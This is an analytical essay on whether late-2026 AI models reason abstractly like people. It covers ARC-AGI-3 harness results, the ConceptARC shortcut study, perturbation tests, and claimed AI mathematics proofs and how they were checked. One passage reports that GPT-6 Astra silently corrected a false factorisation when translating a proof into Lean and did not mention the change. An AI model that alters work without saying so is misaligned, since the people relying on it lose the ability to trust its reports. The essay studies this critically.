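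Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He admitted that different settings make companies harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and costs.

In September ARC Prize reported Astra's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. Astra's score with this harness depended heavily on how long it could think, rising from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, and it scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium up.

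The Standard score is better for comparing different companies' models, since all of them play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers could remember their earlier thinking, while models tested under the Standard conditions lose theirs after every move. ARC Prize's claim that people and machines received identical information is true of the instructions but not of memory. People also saw a coloured picture where the models received text, but this advantage probably mattered less, since the same models could solve some of the games in text form with a better harness.

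The size of the difference also suggests that, with the Standard harness, Astra could find the rules of the games but lost track of them. If it had been unable to find them, remembering its earlier thoughts would not have raised its score to 99.9%. However, the reasoning Astra carries forward is opaque, so outsiders can't inspect it to see how much came from studying the game in front of it.

### Whether Astra plays more efficiently than people

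ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure probably leaves out the levels where Astra got stuck, since ARC Prize's chart of the comparison covers only levels that Astra completed. It can't cover every level of the run that scored 62.7%, because an AI that matched or beat the reference person on 96% of all levels would score above 90%, even if its failures all fell on the levels that count most.

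Even with that restriction, the result counts against the view that machines succeed only by brute force. Astra beat the median player on nearly every level it finished, and it couldn't have done so by trying moves at random, because the designers had rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

The formula measures efficiency only in moves, so it ignores money and the player's prior experience. Astra's 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The human testers played about nine games in a session, which works out at around $15 a game plus the bonus for solving it. Chollet's idea of intelligence was about learning a lot from a little, but Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read. A sceptic could fairly say that version 3 measures how efficiently a system learns a new game, but not how much it took to build that system.

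### Practice or abstract reasoning

A machine might also do well because it has practised. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says the test's creators believe this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. A company can have a model invent new grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts. After millions of these, a new test puzzle will probably resemble one the model has seen.

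The report's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the correct code. It had evidently been trained on plenty of ARC-AGI material, so the format was no longer new to it. This doesn't prove that it had been trained on the answers, since the test puzzles were private.

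Practice on the format can bring even a much smaller system to a high score on version 1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network that the company trained from scratch in about four hours, using only ARC data. It solved roughly 76% of the public test puzzles in version 1, about the same as o3 managed on a private set in 2024, and about 17% in version 2. Nobody would call the network a general reasoner, because it has never learned anything else.

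In version 3, the designers gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones to make practising on lookalikes of the public games less useful. But OpenAI had been studying the benchmark closely for weeks before Astra came out, and outsiders don't know everything that went into its training. ARC Prize also has to send its 55 test games through the companies' own systems, which it says carries a small risk of leaks. Practice may therefore explain part of Astra's score. It is less likely to explain nearly all of it, because the games differ so much from each other and Astra reached 99.9% across the whole set.

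The tests also cover only one kind of abstraction. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* objects that every grid puzzle must have a single correct answer, which the solver reaches by finding the simplest rule that fits. The games in version 3 have definite winning conditions too. A judge who decides whether an old principle covers a new kind of dispute also applies a general rule to a case that looks different, but other judges may reasonably disagree with her. Astra's results provide little evidence about whether a machine can make such judgments as well as a person.

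The evidence now goes against the sceptics' narrower claim that people are better than machines at finding the hidden rule in an unfamiliar puzzle. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on version 2, where the average person scored 60%. Astra's lower score on the private games in version 3 is above the estimated human average on the easier public games. Someone who still relies on premise 1 has to point to other kinds of abstraction, or argue that the machines get their answers in some way that shouldn't count.

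A new version of the test could easily show people ahead again. In March 2026 TBPN Digest reported plans for yearly releases up to a fifth version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the designers look for tasks on which current machines do badly. A low machine score at the launch of version 4 would show that such tasks still exist, but not that machines are worse at abstract reasoning in general. In the same way, a quiz made up only of questions that one contestant had previously got wrong wouldn't show who knows more.

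## Whether machines reach right answers by humanlike abstraction

A solver can get a puzzle right without finding the rule its designer had in mind. Sceptics can therefore accept GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score and still defend premise 1 by arguing that machines use shortcuts. They would need separate evidence for this, since a high score alone doesn't show how a machine reached its answers.

### Clever Hans

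In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and identifying the composers of music. He answered by tapping a hoof. Observers at first suspected a hoax, but Hans could perform even when his trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed slightly, which happened when he had tapped enough times. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst couldn't keep his own expression from changing even when he tried.

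Hans the horse performed excellently on sums but could not do arithmetic. Asking him another thousand sums in the usual way would only have strengthened the apparent evidence that he could. Pfungst needed questions that a horse could answer by adding but not by reading faces.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which summarises her 2025 talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. She thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't assume their subjects have humanlike minds either. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduced an interview in which she set out six principles for doing this. These include watching for one's own habit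 of seeing human qualities in machines, running control experiments that could show a system is using another strategy, varying the test items, and being curious about how a system gets its answers.

She also shows how long such work can take. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill, with a second puppet helping it up and a third pushing it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top in the helping scenes, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing. The original researchers disputed this, and in 2024 a repeat of the experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Most AI models are replaced before they get this much scrutiny.

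### The ConceptARC study

Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, ran this kind of check on abstract reasoning in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2026). They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the same coloured-grid format as the first version of ARC-AGI but easier. It has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as inside and outside or top and bottom.

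They tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt at each grid and had to state its rule along with its answer. The models received the grids as text in one condition, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and as images in the other. The team also varied whether the models could run Python code and, for o3, how much reasoning it could do.

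The human results came from an earlier study on the research platform Prolific. Participants saw the puzzles as images, drew their answers with an editing tool and described the rules they had used. The experimenters kept these descriptions only for correct answers.

Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it fitted the examples and captured the concept behind the puzzle, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant and Claude both wrote roughly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This happened to fit all the examples, so it counted as correct-unintended, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

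Graders have to use judgment to sort the rules. When four team members independently graded 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed about 85% of the time. That agreement is high enough to trust a large difference between groups, but not a difference of a few points.

### How often right answers came with the intended rule

With text input, medium reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but when its answers were correct, it gave the intended rule less often than they did.

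| Group and input | Correct answers | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers rested on an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of the human rules were missing or too vague to grade. Among the rules that could be graded, 91% were the intended ones. If all the ungraded rules were unintended or incorrect, the human total would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since someone who writes a vague description may still have understood the puzzle, but the true gap could be smaller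 than the reported one.

The difference in input is a bigger problem for the comparison. A person who sees a blue square has no reason to think of it as a 1, so people couldn't have used the shortcuts that depended on the number codes. People's rules also used words like "shape" and "line" more often than the models' rules, which used more words like "cell" and "value", but people who had looked at a table of numbers might well have written about cells and values too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. They say their point is that a high score on it doesn't prove humanlike abstraction, and their evidence supports that.

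It also shows that scores can be a poor guide to which model is better at finding the intended rule. Claude and o3 each stated that rule for about 57% of the puzzles, whether or not their answers were right, but o3's score was 21 percentage points higher, partly because Claude gave some answers in the wrong format. In three repeated runs on 48 puzzles without Python, all three models stated the intended rule between 56% and 60% of the time, while their scores ranged from 61% to 74%.

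Small sets of examples make shortcuts easy to find. In one puzzle, o3 had to tell the main colour from one that was out of place. It relied on the out-of-place colour having the higher number in both examples. If the numbers are random, a cue like this fits two examples by chance one time in four, and then works on half of new grids. A solver that tries 20 unrelated cues can expect five to fit. With ten examples, the chance for each cue falls to 1 in 1,024, and probably none of the 20 would fit.

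### When a low score hides competence

The models did far worse with images. Without Python, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% on text to 5.6% on images. Python raised its accuracy on images to 29.2%, mainly by letting it use image-processing software. Gemini and Claude stayed below 7% on images even with Python.

The models' stated rules were often better than their answers. With images and Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, and Gemini gave it for 23.5% while solving only 5.8%. Beger and colleagues found visual mistakes, such as misjudging the size of a grid, in 49% of o3's gradable attempts and 77% of Gemini's. A model that finds the rule but miscounts the columns gets no credit, so judging by the score alone would underestimate its abstract reasoning.

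Producing the answer grid caused trouble, as did interpreting images. On puzzles that required removing stray marks and redrawing everything else, people scored 89% and o3 scored 47% when given the puzzles as text. On counting puzzles, where the answer was often a single short row, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. Some of the gap on the clean-up puzzles is probably because large grids are hard to reproduce exactly. But these puzzles also produced many unintended rules, so copying errors don't explain the whole gap.

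### Whether a stated rule shows how a model reached its answer

A model could reach an answer one way and describe another way afterwards, so the team checked whether each answer matched the rule the model had stated. With text and Python, 98% of o3's answers matched, as did 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's, excluding those the team couldn't grade.

A rule can be consistent with a model's answer without being the rule the model used. If the intended rule and a shortcut both produce the same correct grid, the grid doesn't show which one the model followed. People's descriptions of their own reasoning have the same weakness, since someone can see the answer at once and work out a reason later.

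Wrong answers are more informative. More than half of o3's 117 wrong answers on text came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples. If o3 had correctly applied the intended rule despite stating another, it would have given the right grid. When it instead gave the wrong grid that its stated rule would produce, it most likely used that rule. So the study gives good evidence that o3 sometimes relied on unintended rules, though it can't establish how o3 reached each correct answer.

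The models' rules also varied between the repeated runs, with a model's rule falling into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. The percentages therefore describe a model's tendency to state each kind of rule, and a model that missed the concept on one attempt might have found it on the next.

### Tests that alter familiar problems

A simpler check is to change a problem without changing the reasoning it requires. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles like the one in which abc turns into abd. They shuffled the order of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models tested did much worse.

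For GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024, Apple researchers turned existing school mathematics questions into templates so that they could change the names and numbers. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed. They fell further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In a question about how many kiwis someone had picked, for example, some models subtracted five kiwis described as smaller than average.

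Apple researchers followed it in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles they could make gradually harder. As the puzzles became more complex, reasoning models failed and began to reason less, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

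Critics soon objected to the design. Ten discs require 1,023 moves and fifteen require 32,767, so a model could understand the method perfectly and still run out of space to write every move. Even with enough space, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the ten-disc puzzle without an error only 36% of the time. The critics also reported that models could write a short program to produce the moves, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. These objections account less easily for the drop in reasoning on harder puzzles, but a model might stop early because it detects that the full answer won't fit. The study is therefore good evidence that the models couldn't reliably carry out long procedures, but much weaker evidence that they didn't understand them.

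In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a table that replaced digits and arithmetic signs with other symbols, then asked for a simple sum. In the easiest version, the symbols were meaningless strings of letters. In the hardest, the symbols in the sum formed a question, so that "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. The correct reply is 40896, not Paris. They used five sums at each of five difficulty levels and asked each sum ten times.

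GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% with meaningless strings to 40% with questions that called for a one-word answer. The accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model r1 fell from 96% to 40%. DeepSeek's v3 dropped only from 100% to 88%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 from 100% to 94%. The accuracies reported for GPT-4o and r1 are identical at four of the five levels, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities. Their results for o1 don't support such a broad claim, since o1 answered every sum correctly at the first four levels and missed only three of 50 at the last. They also had no human comparison group. People are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour, so interference from meaning doesn't show that someone can't reason.

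Beger and colleagues tried a similar change on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits that stand for colours in ARC-AGI grids with symbols such as ! and &, and ran the model twice on each set of public puzzles. Its scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67% on version 1, and from 23% in both runs to 17% and 13% on version 2. Because the choice of code for each colour shouldn't matter, they suspect that practice had tuned the model to the usual digits. The symbols may also be harder for a language model to read in a grid. GPT-5.2 still kept more than four-fifths of its score on version 1, so most of its success there didn't depend on the digits.

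Nearly all of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer models vary widely in how well they do. The tests show that language models have often relied on surface details that people ignore. Researchers would have to repeat them on the best models of late 2026 to show that those models still do.

### What the models understood about the games

The games in version 3 of ARC-AGI allow a different kind of check, because each run leaves a record of the moves and often the reasoning. ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 such runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1 May 2026, when both models still scored below 1%.

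The models' most common failure was identifying what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to aim the container and copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as the arcade game *Breakout* and spent its moves testing that idea.

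A third failure most resembles the case of Clever Hans. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, and the model never recovered. According to ARC Prize, the two models also failed in different ways, with Opus 4.7 committing to wrong theories and GPT-5.5 sometimes naming the right one but repeatedly switching to others.

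These runs are good but imperfect evidence that the low scores in May reflected real failures of abstraction. AI coding tools made the first comparison between the models' reasoning and the correct strategies, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate run that prompted it to explain itself, not from the run that produced its score. The plain harness may also have made it harder for a model to retain a good theory, as OpenAI later argued about GPT-5.6 Sol. Lost memory could explain why GPT-5.5 kept switching theories, but not why Opus 4.7 kept the teleporting theory.

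By July the pattern had begun to change. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra, worked out equations for reflections on its own and solved five games that no model had solved before. In September ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing down how each game worked as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves.

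The models had lacked this in May. A rule such as "this key rotates the container, and the side facing up receives the paint" lets a player predict the result of a move it has never tried. The scores suggest that Astra's rules were mostly right, because a player relying on a false theory that happened to work on the first level does worse on later ones. Dozens of moves over several levels also rule out far more accidental cues than two or three example grids do.

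Astra's notes don't prove that it chose its moves by following them, just as stating a rule in ConceptARC doesn't prove that a model used that rule to reach its answer. The notes probably did guide Astra's play on the Standard harness, where a model uses notes to carry its conclusions forward. Researchers could test this by changing one rule in the notes and checking whether Astra's next moves changed to match. The need to save notes may also partly explain why the model wrote so compactly.

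The games also suit this approach because a few logical rules can describe them completely. ARC Prize points out that, unlike much of the real world, the games have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals.

In a March 2026 interview, Riley's *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell said that people need something like a collection of world models to cope with novelty, and that she didn't think language models had that capacity yet. Astra's record is evidence against that view for small artificial worlds, but leaves the question open for larger ones. Mitchell also objected to talk of scheming machines but worried about people handing control to AI and about its use in warfare, so she doesn't think AI is harmless, despite her doubts about its reasoning.

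### Whether the route matters if the answers are right

Sceptics who say machines use shortcuts may mean that a machine will fail on new cases, or that it doesn't think as people do. These complaints are different, because a method can be reliable without being humanlike. Beger and colleagues mention finding patterns in protein sequences as work where an unfamiliar way of reasoning may be welcome. Humanlike methods can also be unreliable; people, for example, got 27% of the ConceptARC puzzles wrong.

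The complaint about reliability is a prediction that researchers can test by altering the problems. If a model uses the number of a colour to find the out-of-place object, it should fail when the colours are renumbered. If its score stays the same after that and many similar changes, the complaint is much weaker, however the model works internally. Astra has passed a demanding version of this test within each game, because new levels kept changing the situation. That doesn't show how well it performs outside such games.

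Whether machines think like people is harder to measure. One approach is to see whether both find the same cases difficult. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) compared them on a detective game that reveals written evidence a little at a time and asks open-ended questions. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. Most features of a case had no systematic effect on how models compared with people, but models did worse on longer cases, and reasoning models had an advantage early on, when there was little evidence. The results weakly suggest some similarity, though a confusing case can be hard for two quite different methods.

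Humanlike abstraction has practical value even when a machine is reliable. A supervisor can often guess where a human colleague will go wrong, because she would find the same things confusing. She is less likely to foresee a mistake that depends on how the software numbers colours. If a machine explains its work in concepts she shares, she can also spot a faulty rule before it produces a wrong answer.

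The two complaints affect the argument about danger differently. Someone who says only that machines don't think like people can keep premise 1 however high the machines score, but has to defend premise 3 for machines that reliably solve unfamiliar problems by other means.

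## Whether the remaining human advantages will last

A human lead over machines can disappear within a year or two, so the argument against a serious threat needs premise 2, which says that AI will continue to lack humanlike abstract reasoning for as long as it matters. In November 2026, people still seem better at finishing long jobs without a mistake, doing open-ended research, learning from little data and acting in the physical world. In July 2025 they were also far better at research mathematics, but much of that lead has since gone.

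### Where people still lead

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on long computer tasks that use ordinary programs. In June 2026, agents fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, probably in part because errors accumulate over many steps, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If errors are independent, an agent with a 1.6% chance of error at each step will finish about 20% of 100-step tasks. Halving that chance to 0.8% would raise the share to about 45%, so this human advantage could shrink quickly. The June figure also predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than earlier models on the games in ARC-AGI-3, so it may already be out of date.

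In a slightly newer study of open-ended research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and people who have already done the research their own way may be hard to please. Still, the study suggests that the agents lacked judgment about what to investigate and what counts as a finding more than they lacked technical skill.

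Humans need far less data than AI over a whole education, but a trained model can pick up a new task from very little. The blogger Twilight Patriot, in *Can Machines Think Redux*, writes that AI needs hundreds of thousands of times more text or images than a human writer or artist will ever see. The figure is plausible for text. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million by the age of 20, and a hundred thousand times that is 15 trillion, the right order of magnitude for a large model. Once trained, however, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. For someone worried about what a finished system can do, its efficiency on new tasks matters more than the amount of data used to train it.

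People's lead in the physical world is probably the safest of the four for now. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times in a day, while a robot has to make its attempts in real time and may break something when it fails. Simulations help, but only as far as they resemble the world. This advantage helps protect jobs like plumbing, but it does little to support premise 2 because it has little to do with abstract reasoning.

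### How the lead in research mathematics shrank

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a version that Epoch had corrected in June. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the earlier set contained errors, but those errors can't explain the 5%. Even if half of the original answers had been wrong, a model that could do all the mathematics would have scored around 50%.

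These problems had known answers. On 8 September OpenAI announced the solution of a problem that didn't, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f any outside force. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model to work on the problem. They took about 88 hours.

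Their theorem covers every positive viscosity. It says that some smooth force, confined to a limited region, can take a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time t = 1, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how the construction works:

1. Start with a swirling flow that collapses towards a point, getting faster as it shrinks. It doesn't quite obey the equations, because some of the momentum it needs is missing.
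2. Add small, rapid pulses whose average effect supplies the missing momentum. The flow's own shear amplifies each pulse, and viscosity then damps it, so it stays confined to a small region.
3. The pulses introduce new, smaller errors. Correct those with further pulses and adjustments, and repeat.
4. Treat whatever is left as the outside force, which stays smooth right up to the blow-up.

The top speed grows at least in proportion to (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a small positive number. Whenever the remaining time, 1 − t, shrinks by a factor of 100, this lower bound rises slightly more than tenfold.

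Specialists disagree about how much this settles. Clay's official problem allows an outside force, but most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that "the most important problem is unsolved". Later in September three mathematicians showed in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Their result concerns analytic forces, which meet a stricter condition than smoothness. These include zero force but not the force in OpenAI's construction. Howlett says the model exploited a loophole, which is a little harsh, since Clay wrote the option of a force into the problem and human mathematicians had been pursuing it for years.

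The model also had a lot of human work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had laid out a way to construct a force that triggers a blow-up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year with help from AI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to a blog post by Willison (2026), OpenAI began its attempt in September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts he and Alpöge had typed into its coding tool, and says he got no answer on that point. OpenAI denies that the model drew on his unpublished work. Outsiders can't check this, so the proof is better evidence that machines can finish a hard research programme than that they can start one.

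A single disputed case would be weak evidence of a general ability, but on 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group settles one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong. The Week's *Proof* quotes a complaint in Wired that OpenAI used "brute force" on Navier–Stokes. That is a fair description of an effort that used 10,000 agents, but it fits the new results less well, because the average one took only about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

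### What outsiders have verified

Much of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language for proofs. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the software checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and accepted axioms. Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about, or whether the formal proof matches an accompanying paper written in English.

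Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate the problem with a school-level example. They gave Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but that product equals −1. When they asked for a Lean version of the argument, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. Lean's approval of that proof therefore did not show that the original argument was valid.

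They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes material. In one lemma, for example, the paper's estimate requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and uses a different calculation. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other.

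Lei and Ren (2026) have done some of that work. In September, in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, they called OpenAI's result a major advance and began a readable account of it, which they completed in November. They claim no original mathematics, but they simplified several steps and added a model that makes the core of the flow clearer. Their papers are still preprints. As of 12 September there was no refereed independent verification, according to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026).

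By mid-November 2026 the main claims stood as follows.

| OpenAI's claim | What outsiders have checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force (8 September) | The Lean code supports the theorem (Bastounis and colleagues). A two-part account reworks the construction (Lei and Ren) | The written proof and the Lean code differ. The case without a force is untouched |
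| 722 manuscripts (6 October) | Some proofs have Lean versions. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 | When they came out, OpenAI's independent advisory group had not endorsed them and many had no outside check (International Business Times) |
| The Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October) | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study | No outside confirmation by early November |
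| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (26 October) | Five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem | OpenAI has not released the written proof. The "mass gap" half of the problem is unsolved |

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error in one manuscript, on which the other two depended. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the 14 revisions addressed faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only errors found quickly, and reading hundreds of research papers takes months.

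The claims of 26 October are harder to judge. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any program can solve a certain kind of problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians' frustration with papers that are almost impenetrable and, for Yang–Mills theory, with a 1,147-page proof they couldn't see at all. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and proving that it exists means showing that its equations are mathematically sound. On 10 November the physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess that proof said they were satisfied, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written version.

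People are still better than AI at making proofs useful to each other. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians value this human advantage highly, but it offers little reassurance about the danger from AI, because a system can use a result that nobody else understands.

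So the Navier–Stokes theorem is probably true, the existence of Yang–Mills theory has good support, and the rest of the collection will take longer to assess. Even on a cautious reading, these results refute the idea that a human lead in difficult abstract work must last for many years. They are weaker evidence about other fields. A model can practise on mathematical problems almost without limit because the problems have exact statements and software can check the answers, but no program can check whether a research question was worth asking.

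### Arguments that language models will stall

Yann LeCun's main argument, which he made with the computer scientist Jacob Browning in 2023, is that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes this and reports their remedy, a machine that learns by interacting with its surroundings. A child knows that a full cup spills when it tips long before she can say so, and people seldom write such things down because everybody already knows them. On this view, a model trained only on text lacks a large part of what people reason with.

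This may be correct without implying that progress will stall, because developers no longer train models on language alone. Models also learn from images, and from trying problems and finding out whether their answers were right. The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, whom Brookings cites in support of the same diagnosis, want agents to learn from data they generate by acting in an environment. A proof checker is a very narrow environment of this sort. So LeCun's argument is a good reason to expect slow progress where feedback is slow or expensive, as in robotics, but a weaker reason to expect it in programming or mathematics.

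Gary Marcus's main complaint is that neural networks are unreliable. A network that learns from examples may get a sum right in one wording and wrong in another, because nothing guarantees that it applies the same rule each time. Brookings says he thinks developers will have to return to symbolic systems, in which programs follow explicit rules. Some evidence from 2025 supports him. GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, down from nearly 60% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI's newest reasoning models made them up more often than the ones before them, so better reasoning evidently didn't automatically make the models more reliable.

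Since then developers have partly taken Marcus's advice. Python and Lean are symbolic systems, and a language model that writes a program or a formal proof leaves the rule-following to software that applies the rules exactly. He can fairly say that this supports his diagnosis, but it undermines the forecast sceptics draw from it, because a weakness that developers can fix by adding a tool doesn't hold back the whole system. His criticism still applies to work that no tool can check, where small errors accumulate as they do in OSWorld's computer tasks.

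Sceptics also cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for AI researchers. In its March 2025 report, 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This is decent evidence of expert opinion at the time, but the question covered only existing approaches. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to invent what was missing within two years. The responses also don't show how far scaling would get before it failed, and a system could fall short of general intelligence while surpassing people in most of the abilities that matter for a particular danger.

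Brookings adds, more generally, that exponential growth in a finite system can't continue forever. Alexander's reply to Pinker applies here too, since the limit needn't lie just below human ability. Someone with no idea where the limit lies should spread her expectations over many possible levels, only a small share of which will fall in a narrow gap between machines and people. His reply is strong for abilities in which machines have nearly caught up, but weaker where they are far behind, because a wider gap contains more of the possible limits.

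One fairly good reason why human ability might be special is that models first learn by imitating what people wrote, and a perfect imitator of people would be about as good as people. Twilight Patriot makes a version of this argument when he writes that AI "lives and moves in averages and interpolations". This would explain bland prose but not a proof that no person had found, because a model that learns from whether its answer was correct can go beyond its human examples. So the limit should hold best where the only available feedback is human opinion, such as whether an essay is wise. A sceptic could build a respectable case for premise 2 on this, though only for some kinds of reasoning.

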